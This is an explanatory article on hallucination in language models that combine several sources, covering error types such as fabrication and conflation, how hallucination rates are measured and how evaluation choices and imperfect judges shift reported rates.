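# Hallucination in large language models that combine information from different sources: causes and measured rates

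## What hallucination means when a model works from several sources

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or that the model's sources do not support. The term covers both an invented court case and a wrong date in an otherwise sound summary. People now routinely give a model several documents, tables or web pages and ask for one answer or report. These tasks have their own kinds of failure, because a model can take accurate material from good sources and still write something untrue. Published hallucination rates for such tasks range from about 1% to about 75%, and much of that range comes from differences in what studies count as a hallucination.

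### How a model writes, and why people give it sources

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next and the system picks one, without checking any statement against the facts. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters and on the text in its context window. The parameters are numbers adjusted during training, and they hold much of what the training text contained, though not in readable form. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can use at once, and it has to fit the user's request, any documents and the answer so far.

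In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system searches for passages that match the request and places them in the context window before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and built an early version on Wikipedia, which they split into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their model predicted each token yᵢ with a probability p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁), where x is the question, z is a retrieved passage, and y₁…yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens already written. In one of their two designs, each token could draw on a different passage, so a single sentence could combine content from several documents.

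Researchers expected sources to reduce invention because a model without them has only its parameters, which are hard to inspect or update. A passage in the context window makes the fact available to the model and gives the reader something to check. Early results supported this expectation. Human raters compared 452 pairs of Jeopardy quiz questions, each with one question from the RAG model and one from a model without retrieval. They judged the RAG question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other in 7.1%. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) reported that retrieval cut chatbots' hallucinated responses by over 60%.

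A model that retrieves passages still uses knowledge stored in its parameters. The model that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8% of the test questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. When it wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the weight on the relevant passage was high at the start and then flattened out, apparently because the parameters were enough to finish the title. A model with sources therefore draws on both the sources and its parameters, and the finished text doesn't show which words came from which.

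### Faithful to the sources, or true of the world

A text is faithful if it agrees with the sources the model received, and factual if what it says is true, whatever the sources contain. It can be either one without being the other.

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, created a clear example of a faithful falsehood, an answer that matches its source but is false. He published a joke article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the episode as an AI incident because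 the false claims had already reached users.

News summaries can show the reverse case, in which a detail is true but the source doesn't support it. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker", whom the model's summary calls European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. His job title and first name are correct, but neither appears in the article.

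Two studies differ sharply on how often such additions are true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted as hallucinated any stretch of a summary that the article did not support. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the article, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. Over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries and found 441 that were unsupported but true and 421 that were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. Both teams used one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They tested different models, all long superseded, and Cao's team counted single items while Maynez's team counted stretches of text of any length, so neither figure transfers to current systems.

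Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is an error. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus, and favoured accepting additions that are correct and improve the summary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepts that such additions could improve summaries. Accepting them seems harder to justify when someone has asked what a particular set of documents contains, because a reader who checks the documents will not find the addition and has no way to tell whether it is correct.

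In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a text contains a hallucination depends on choices the evaluator has to make: what counts as the reference world, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They define a text as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. They give the example of a passage that states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model that, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the evaluator treats the passage as the authority, but correct if the authority is the real world.

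Liu and colleagues' definition also allows a third verdict, "unknown". In another of their examples, the retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country, and the model gives it a population of two million. That figure cannot be confirmed or refuted, so they mark it unknown, and an unknown claim alone does not make the text a hallucination. The 2020 rule for summaries would count it as a hallucination because the document does not support it. Studies using these two definitions could therefore report different hallucination rates for the same output.

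Recent work mostly uses "hallucination" for both factual errors and unfaithfulness to the context. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, applies the term to output that appears credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types. The terminology is not yet settled, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping schemes in use.

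### Kinds of error

Fabrication is a claim that no available source supports. Taken strictly, this definition includes correct claims, such as Mr Juncker's title, if no available source supports them. Misattribution is a claim credited to a source that does not support it, though another source may. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, separate the two when they audit deep research agents, systems that plan, search the web repeatedly and write a cited report. They first check a claim against the document it cites. If that document does not support it, they search everything the agent retrieved. They count the claim as a misattribution if they find support elsewhere and as a fabrication if they find none, even if it carries a citation. The distinction matters in practice because a new citation can repair a misattributed claim but not a fabricated one.

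Conflation combines facts about different things, or from different sources, into one statement that none of those facts supports. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a figure in American football. Asked for a biography, Llama-13b-chat described one man who was born in 1936, like the swimmer, and died in 1970, like the football figure. Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography, but the facts belong to two different men. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) reports the same merging in models given documents about different people or things with the same name, such as the several people named Michael Jordan.

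Chiang and Lee measured how much conflation goes unnoticed when facts are checked separately. They had people check 100 biographies from each of three models in two ways. When each fact could match any person with the same name, 94.8% of Llama-13b-chat's facts were supported. When all the facts that seemed to describe one person had to match the same person, the figure fell to 78.4%. For the version of ChatGPT available at the time, it fell from 98.3% to 92.1%. Models can also combine true facts wrongly when no names are shared. For example, Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan and Tokyo has about 14 million people, but it is nonsense to say that the first fact causes the second.

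Overgeneralisation is a conclusion broader than the source's own. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three forms of it in 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models:

- The summary drops a quantifier, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients.
- A past-tense finding moves into the present, so that what a drug did in one trial becomes what it does.
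- A finding turns into advice.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a broad conclusion of this sort. Of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 65 did, and 80 did when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. For ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the increase over the originals ranged from 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and test, while Claude models showed the smallest increases. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original text and did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so these figures measure faithfulness to the source.

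### How sources differ, and how much a request asks for

Sources are heterogeneous when they differ in ways that affect how to combine them. The most visible difference is format. *TableRAG* (2025), which describes a system for answering questions over tables and prose, separates questions that one type of source can answer from questions that need both. Sources in the same format can also differ in genre. A guess in a chat message and a decision in a policy document may use the same words but carry very different weight. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) includes questions to be answered from Slack messages, GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to code), meeting transcripts and internal documents.

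Sources can differ in date, and a later document can replace an earlier one without mentioning it. They also differ in reliability, from an official record to a reporter's joke page. Two sources can be about different subjects with the same name, as the pages on the two Dick Hanleys are. Sources can also disagree or only seem to, often because they differ in one of these other ways. For example, two conflicting figures may be for different years or different towns.

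Task breadth is the number of separate facts, aspects or items that a request calls for. "When did the bridge open?" has a breadth of one, while "Write a history of the bridge" may have a breadth of fifty, even when the model uses the same documents for both.

### An invented example: the Arden buses

In an invented case, council minutes record that the town of Arden approved buying up to 40 electric buses. A later budget table lists 36 buses at 18.4 million. A news story reports that Arden has bought 12 buses, but it is about another town with the same name. A user gives a model all three sources and asks what Arden has done about electric buses. The model writes, "Arden bought 40 electric buses for 18.4 million."

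Every part of that sentence appears in a source, but no source supports the sentence as a whole. The 40 electric buses in the minutes were a maximum, the 18.4 million in the budget table was the price of 36 buses, and the purchase in the news story took place in a different town. A reader who looks up either figure will still find it in the sources. The error also carries over to anything calculated from the sentence, such as the price per bus, which comes to 460,000 instead of about 511,000.

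This is conflation. Small changes to the wording produce the other errors:

| The model writes | Kind of error | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "A Dutch firm will build Arden's buses." | Fabrication | No source names a manufacturer. |
| "According to the council minutes, 36 buses will cost 18.4 million." | Misattribution | The figures are in the budget table and not in the minutes. |
| "Arden has 12 electric buses and has budgeted for 36 more." | Conflation of subjects | The 12 buses belong to the other Arden. |
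| "The council approved 40 electric buses." | Overgeneralisation | The limit "up to" has gone. |
| "Arden is switching its whole fleet to electric buses." | Overgeneralisation | The sources cover a purchase of limited size. |
| "Arden, a river port, approved up to 40 electric buses." | True but unsupported, if Arden is a river port | No source mentions a river or a port. |
| "Arden has set aside 18.4 million for 36 buses." | Faithful but false, if a clerk mistyped 14.8 million | The sentence matches the table, and the table is wrong. |

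The sources support the answer "The council approved up to 40 electric buses, and a later budget lists 36 buses at 18.4 million." This answer states the approved limit and the budget figures separately and leaves out the other town. It also reports no conflict, because 36 is within the limit of 40.

A user might instead ask for a full report on Arden's bus programme. Such a report would normally cover the manufacturer, delivery dates, routes and charging depots, but the three documents mention none of these. For each item, the model can abstain by stating that the sources do not give the answer, or it can fill the gap with something plausible.

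## How factual error in generated text is measured

Measuring factual error in generated text normally takes four steps: splitting the text into claims, choosing the evidence to check them against, judging each claim, and combining the judgments into a score. Most published hallucination rates come from some version of this procedure. The choices made at each step can double or halve the score for the same text.

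### Splitting the text into claims

Later work follows the approach that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) took in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of those sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A biography contained between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system.

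The way a text is split into claims affects its score. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that FActScore's splitter left pronouns unresolved, so claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game" were checked without the person's name. SAFE, a fact-checking system released with the LongFact set of test prompts (Wei et al., 2024), adds steps to rewrite vague references and discard irrelevant claims. It still produced claims such as "3.2 is a number", and it split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Trivial claims like these are nearly always true, so including them in the total lowers the measured hallucination rate.

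Song and colleagues instead propose VeriScore, a metric that extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute and skips advice, opinion and fiction. Three raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements, although the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) lists three requirements for splitting a text into claims. The claims must follow from the text, they must cover everything verifiable in it, and each must keep its meaning when read alone. The third seems the hardest to meet when the text draws on several sources. For example, if a claim mentions "Arden" without specifying which Arden, a checker could count it as supported by a news story about the wrong town.

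### Choosing the evidence

FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and VeriScore check them against Google search results. These methods come close to measuring factuality. Studies of summaries and of RAG usually check claims against the documents the model received, which measures faithfulness. Evaluators of cited reports may check each sentence only against the source it cites. Some researchers instead generate the documents themselves from facts they already know.

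Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their score:

- Nobody would dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
- Every fact matters equally.
- The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

FActScore checks generated biographies against Wikipedia because this pairing meets the score's assumptions reasonably well. One assumption is that information in the source does not conflict, and the paper warns against applying the score to sources where it frequently does. Heterogeneous sources often break this assumption, because two documents can each support a different figure for the same thing.

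Claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes can be very common. Song and colleagues had three annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and left the other 42% undecided, usually because no result mentioned some part of the claim. Under VeriScore, both contradicted and undecided claims count as unsupported, so 45% of these claims are unsupported even though the search results contradicted only 2.8%.

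### Combining the verdicts

A text's FActScore is the share of its factual claims that are supported, and one minus that score is a hallucination rate per claim. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71.5%. A model can raise its score by declining hard prompts, which removes them from the average, or by making only the few claims it is most likely to get right.

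The LongFact and SAFE work added a measure of quantity to deal with this. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, then:

- precision P = S / (S + N)
- recall R = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that K has to be chosen because in most cases nobody can list every claim that an ideal long answer should contain.

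Two invented answers show how the score behaves:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall, K = 64 | F1@64 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Answer B | 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

Answer A scores almost twice as high as Answer B when K is 64, despite having ten times as many unsupported claims, but it scores lower than Answer B when K is 20. Song and colleagues set K for each type of task to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, so adding a few models that write long answers could change how the others rank.

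The score rewards length quite strongly until S reaches K. Below that point, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K), and adding a batch of claims raises the score whenever the supported share of that batch is more than half the current score. Answer B therefore gains from any batch in which more than about 24% of the claims are supported. Adding 20 claims, half of them unsupported, raises its F1@64 from 0.47 to 0.57 but also raises its share of unsupported claims from 5% to 27%. That may be reasonable for a reader who wants many facts and will check them, but a high F1@K does not imply a low hallucination rate.

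### What the rate is a share of

If 2% of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a 50-claim answer contains no error is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of such answers contain at least one. That share is about 18% for 10-claim answers and 98% for 200-claim answers. A report could therefore accurately give the same model's error rate as 2%, 18%, 64% or 98%, depending on whether it counts wrong claims or answers with errors, and on how long the answers are.

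Errors are probably not independent. Min and colleagues found more of them towards the end of a biography, and suggest that early mistakes lead to later ones. Converting a per-claim error rate into a per-answer rate therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster. If 2% of claims are wrong and each answer contains 50 claims, the share of answers with an error could be as low as 2%, if all the errors fall in answers that are wrong throughout, or as high as 100%, if each answer contains one.

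Two well-known benchmarks differ in what they count. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of hallucinated claims among those that could be extracted and verified. The rate was about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, on questions chosen to be difficult. The company Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), reports the share of a model's summaries that contain a hallucination, for articles with a median length of 217 words. A rate of 5% on the leaderboard means that one summary in 20 contains a hallucination. HalluHard's answers contain about 12 claims each, judging by the sample its human annotators checked, so a rate of 5% there would mean errors in nearly half of the answers if errors were independent.

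Some studies use a third denominator, the questions that the sources do not answer, and count how often the model answers them anyway. If the sources do not answer 100 of 1,000 questions and the model invents answers to 30 of those 100, the rate is 30% of unanswerable questions but 3% of all questions. Neither rate includes mistakes on the other 900 questions.

Smaller scoring decisions also affect the measured error rate. In the FActScore study, annotators marked some facts in PerplexityAI's biographies as irrelevant, often because the system had copied unrelated text from its search results. These facts stay in the score's denominator but don't count as supported, so 28.5% of facts are scored as lacking support. Removing the irrelevant facts from the denominator would lower that figure to about 15%.

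### Human annotators, entailment models and LLM judges

Human annotation is the usual standard, but it is slow. For HalluHard, two postgraduates took around ten hours to annotate just over 120 claims because they first had to understand the academic papers. They agreed on 92.5% of decisions about whether a source supported the content of a claim.

Human labels contain mistakes, though researchers normally treat them as correct when testing automatic judges. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older sets of labelled news summaries. Where the models agreed with each other but not with the label, two human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases in one set and 87% in the other. The adjudicators had co-written the paper and could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. Even so,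 some of the errors that such benchmarks count against automatic judges are probably errors in the labels.

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. It is typically small and needs little compute. Many of these models compare a sentence of the summary with a sentence or short passage of the source, which works poorly when a claim depends on two passages that are far apart.

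An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the evidence and either a single claim or the whole text, and is asked for a verdict. Some judges also run their own searches. FActScore's automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true or false. Its results show that a judge can get the overall score right while getting many individual facts wrong. As a judge, ChatGPT was more accurate on individual facts than a method built on a much smaller model, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so it overestimated the scores of two of the three systems by 5 to 7 points. The other method made mistakes in both directions, which largely cancelled out. It came within 1.4 points of the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but was off by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI.

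Judges may also be least accurate on the most important claims. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six language models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Overall accuracy does not show this difference because it weights every claim equally.

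### FaithBench, a test of judges on hard cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench*, a benchmark of summaries that are difficult for automatic detectors. They took summaries by ten models from Vectara's leaderboard, ran five detectors over them, and kept the passages on which the detectors disagreed most, reasoning that obvious hallucinations do not need expert attention. After removing passages with stray captions and advertisements, they had 66 left, each with ten summaries.

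Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked suspect spans in the summaries and labeled each one. "Unwanted" meant a clear and harmful hallucination. "Benign" meant that the source passage did not support the words but common knowledge or logic did, so a reader would accept them. "Questionable" meant that people could reasonably disagree. Each summary was assigned the worst label given to any part of it.

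The team measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes, 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with consistent ones, and 0.58 with questionable as a third category. These figures are from after the annotators discussed their disagreements. Before those discussions, alpha could be as low as 0.

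The measured rate depends on which labels are counted. Of GPT-4o's summaries, 39% contained an unwanted hallucination. The rate rises to 52% when questionable hallucinations are included, and to 66% when benign ones are also included. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations were counted, but tied for seventh when all three labels were, because it often added benign material. The team selected the passages for difficulty, so these rates do not apply to ordinary summaries.

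Detectors scored close to chance on FaithBench. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hallucinated summaries and on sound ones, ranged from 45% to 58%, while guessing would score 50%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark uses summaries that detectors disagreed about, and detectors that disagree cannot all be right. Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on FaithBench and three other datasets. With one widely used prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 80% to 85% on the other three and 62.5% on FaithBench.

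Tamber's team then showed the judge how people had labelled the nine other summaries of the same article. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84% this way on a version of FaithBench with 75 passages. With the benign and questionable summaries left out, it flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. The method needs articles that people have already annotated, so it suits a leaderboard with a fixed set of texts much better than a new collection of documents.

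### Judges on long and multi-document evidence

Most passages in FaithBench have between 106 and 380 words. When the evidence spans many pages or several documents, a judge must first find the relevant part, and recent tests suggest that many failures happen at this stage.

In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a test from 337 responses to stories, articles and government reports that averaged about 17,500 tokens, and planted errors in half of the responses. A checker with a limit of 8,000 tokens truncated the input in 95% of cases and found 6% of the hallucinations. A version with a limit of 32,000 tokens found 55%. A language model wrote the planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, but the gap between the two versions is too large for this to explain. A low hallucination rate from the short-context checker would therefore be very weak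 evidence that a text was accurate.

Fact-checkers that rely on web search can also wrongly reject claims that the evidence supports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested fact-checkers on 621 claims from research reports by AI agents, where the evidence for one claim may be spread across several papers. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported claims, apparently because search results rarely contain a single passage that matches such a claim. Its published precision and recall imply that it rejected about two thirds of all the claims, although only about two fifths were unsupported.

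Huang's team built a fact-checking agent that finds full documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about each one. It judged 83.4% of the benchmark's claims correctly with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% with GPT-5. The benchmark may favour the agent somewhat, because human experts revised the labels after auditing the agent's verdicts.

The experts had PhD-level training and worked on reports within their own specialties, but at first they correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers, most of which contained deliberate errors. After three rounds of auditing verdicts and evidence from AI agents, their accuracy reached 90.9%. They dropped a correct answer because of a wrong agent in only 2.8% of cases. A single pass by one expert does not seem accurate enough to serve as the standard for claims of this kind.

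Fan and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to search snippets. SAFE uses only the short extracts that Google returns, so it can reject a true claim whose support is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. Their own judge downloads web pages and PDFs. It agreed with the human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the content, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The gap is about seven claims out of around 120, so it is suggestive at most.

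Smaller automatic metrics have a different weakness in that their scores can change when a summary is reworded. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) rewrote summaries of long texts in ways that should not change their meaning, for example with synonyms or logically equivalent negations. All six metrics they tested, including two entailment models, gave the rewritten versions different scores. For legal judgments and fiction, scores also tended to fall when a claim overlapped with many parts of the source. For answers drawn from several scientific papers, many of the metrics gave such claims higher scores, possibly because several papers repeated the same point. The study had no human labels, so it could not measure how often the scores were wrong.

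### How judge error changes a measured rate

An imperfect judge changes a hallucination rate in a way that simple algebra can describe. Let p be the true share of claims that are hallucinated. The judge's sensitivity is the share of hallucinated claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. It correctly flags p × sensitivity of all claims. It also wrongly flags some of the sound claims, which make up 1 − p of the total. Adding the two gives:

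measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Take a true rate of 5%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The judge correctly flags 4% of all claims and wrongly flags 4.75%, so the measured rate is 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged claims are sound. With the same judge, other true rates come out as follows:

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.75% |
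| 5% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

This judge overstates rates below 20% and understates rates above it. It also shrinks the differences between models. A model with a true rate of 1% has a fifth as many errors as one with 5%, but their measured rates are 5.75% and 8.75%. As models improve, the judge's false alarms make up a larger share of their measured rates. Tamber's best judge had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87% on hard summaries. If those figures held for a model that hallucinated in 5% of its summaries, the measured rate would be about 17%.

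If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the equation can be turned round:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, that is 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled, and include the uncertainty of that sample in the confidence interval. In one of their examples, the judge correctly recognises 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. An interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 labelled examples, however many unlabelled answers the judge scores.

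Measuring a low hallucination rate takes more labels than that. In the example above, a measured rate of 8.75% corresponds to a true rate of 2.4% if specificity is 93%, 5% if it is 95%, and 7.5% if it is 97%. Estimating specificity to within two percentage points takes about 450 hand-labelled sound claims. With a smaller sample, few evaluators could tell whether the model's true rate was closer to 2% or 8%.

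The correction can also fail when the judge is weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the correction's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, then approaches zero, so small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. Reusing one model's calibration set for another model is also risky, because the corrected comparison could confidently pick the wrong model as the more accurate one. On biology questions from a multiple-choice benchmark, the denominator was 0.38 when Mistral Large judged answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when it judged answers by Gemma 3.

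*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in conversations with transaction agents and reported none in one test. A reported rate near zero from such a judge is compatible with a wide range of true rates, and a count of zero can't be scaled up to account for missed defects.

### What claim-by-claim checking misses

A text can pass every factual check and still omit what the reader most needs. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate generated biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. FActScore does not penalise this omission. F1@K would lower the biography's score only for having too few supported facts, and adding any other supported facts would raise it again.

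*Beyond Precision* (2026) measures omission more directly. It extracts a list of relevant facts from documents retrieved for the question, then counts how many of them the answer covers. This should be easier when a user supplies the documents, because the list is then limited to facts in those documents. Someone still has to decide which facts matter. A report on Arden that gave the approved limit of 40 buses but left out the later budget for 36 would contain no false claim, but it would mislead anyone who used it for planning.

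Splitting text into separate facts can also hide conflation, as Chiang and Lee found with biographies of people who share a name. A judge could pass both halves of "Arden has 12 electric buses and has budgeted for 36 more", because the news story about the other town supports the first half and the budget table supports the second. D-FActScore, a variant meant for such cases, groups facts by the person or thing they describe.

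Splitting a text into separate facts can also lose the order of events and the causal links between them. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) proposes a score that checks the sequence of events as well as each event, since a text can list true events in an order that implies something false. Causal claims are harder to check. Song and colleagues cite the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting this statement into smaller facts removes the connection it asserts. VeriScore keeps such statements whole, but a search for the full statement often fails to retrieve relevant documents, and the claim then counts as unsupported even if it is true.

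## Adding more documents

A second document can supply a fact that the first one lacks, but it can also supply a wrong name, a repeated point or a figure that applies to something else. The net effect is hard to measure because adding documents also makes the input longer and changes how many facts the answer should contain. In the most detailed test on summaries, going from two documents to ten hardly changed the measured hallucination rate for most models. Tests of question answering suggest that irrelevant documents reduce accuracy somewhat, especially if they are on the same topic as the question, while documents that contain something the answer needs improve it.

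### Summaries of two to ten documents

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested how five models from that year summarise sets of news articles and sets of conversations. The documents came from SummHay (Laban and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 500 news articles and 500 conversations, each about 750 words long. GPT-4o wrote them from lists of "insights", which are pieces of information such as a sales figure or a patient's answer to a doctor. Every insight appears in at least six documents, no insight contradicts another, and the collection records which insights each document contains. An evaluator therefore knows in advance what a correct summary should include, which is rare with real documents.

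Belem's team grouped documents on the same topic into sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 and sampled 500 sets of each size for news and for conversations. (Their appendix lists only 341 two-document sets of conversations, so that sample was probably smaller.) The prompt named a subtopic and asked for a concise bulleted list of every insight about it, with no limit on the number of points. GPT-4o mini then compared the points with the reference insights for that subtopic and labelled each match full, partial or absent. The team calculated two scores for each summary and averaged them over all summaries:

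- hallucination rate = points that match no reference insight / all points in the summary
- recall = reference insights that the summary covers / all reference insights

The average hallucination rate, meaning the share of unmatched points in a summary, was between 20% and 45% for news and between 52% and 75% for conversations, depending on the model and the number of documents. Going from two documents to ten changed the rate by about five percentage points or less for most models, though Gemini 1.5 Flash's rate rose by up to ten. Recall fell much more clearly, so summaries of larger sets left out more of the relevant material.

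In a variant of the task, the models had to report only insights that at least two of the documents shared. Someone who trusts repeated information more might well ask for this. The models wrote shorter summaries, but their hallucination rates rose by an average of 10.5 points for news and 4.2 points for conversations.

### What the 75% counts

The measure counts any point that is missing from the reference list, including accurate points that are off the subtopic, repeated or too general to be useful. A rate of 75% therefore does not mean that the models invented three quarters of what they wrote.

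Two of the researchers checked more than 700 points from two-document summaries against the documents and sorted the errors into four classes. They published each class's share for news only. The table gives the range across the five models. The shares add up to more than 100% because one point could belong to several classes.

| Class of error | What it covers | Share of errors, all insights requested | Share of errors, only shared insights requested |
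|---|---|---|---|
| Pedantic | Correct points that add nothing, such as a paraphrase of the subtopic or a closing takeaway | 52–79% | 16–53% |
| Instruction inconsistency | Points that are off the subtopic, redundant, or not shared when the prompt asked for shared ones | 23–87% | 71–86% |
| Context inconsistency | Details that the model exaggerated, narrowed or oversimplified | 11–36% | 9–17% |
| Fabrication | Points that the documents contradict or do not support | 0–9% | 0–2% |

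Only context inconsistency and fabrication are failures of faithfulness. When the prompt asked for all insights, together they made up about a fifth of the errors for four of the models and up to two fifths for Qwen 2. If those shares held for all the news summaries, a hallucination rate of 20% to 45% would mean that roughly 4% to 18% of all points were unfaithful. This estimate is rough because it is based on a few dozen errors per model, but it is probably closer to what most readers understand by hallucination.

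The higher rate for shared insights has a similar explanation. In the news summaries, 59% to 67% of all errors under that prompt were points that appeared in only one document. Such a point can be accurate, but the model wrongly listed it as shared by several documents, which matters if the reader takes the list as corroborated.

The highest rates come from conversations, for which there is no published breakdown by class. The appendix does give some relevant figures for three of the models. These are GPT-4o's:

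| Conversations in the set | Average reference insights on the subtopic | Points matching none of them | Points matching no insight on any subtopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 71% | 64% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 59% | 51% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 56% | 47% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 56% | 48% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 56% | 45% |

GPT-4o's hallucination rate fell by 15 percentage points between two conversations and ten, with most of the drop at the third conversation. The likely reason is that larger sets have more reference insights. The scoring matches points to insights one to one and counts unmatched points as hallucinations, so if there are only two insights, a summary with six accurate points has a rate of at least 67%. The models tended to write more points than there were insights when the sets were small. Errors could therefore increase while the measured rate stays nearly flat, because each added document also gives the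 summary more insights to match.

Off-topic points account for little of GPT-4o's hallucination rate on conversations, since most of its unmatched points matched no insight on any subtopic. These could be generic remarks, real errors, or accurate details missing from the reference list. Missing details seem quite plausible, because a pair of conversations ran to about 2,050 tokens but contained only about five listed insights. Belem and colleagues assume that the list covers everything relevant because GPT-4o wrote the documents from it. In their hand check, most of the points that the judge had wrongly marked as hallucinations merged two broader ideas.

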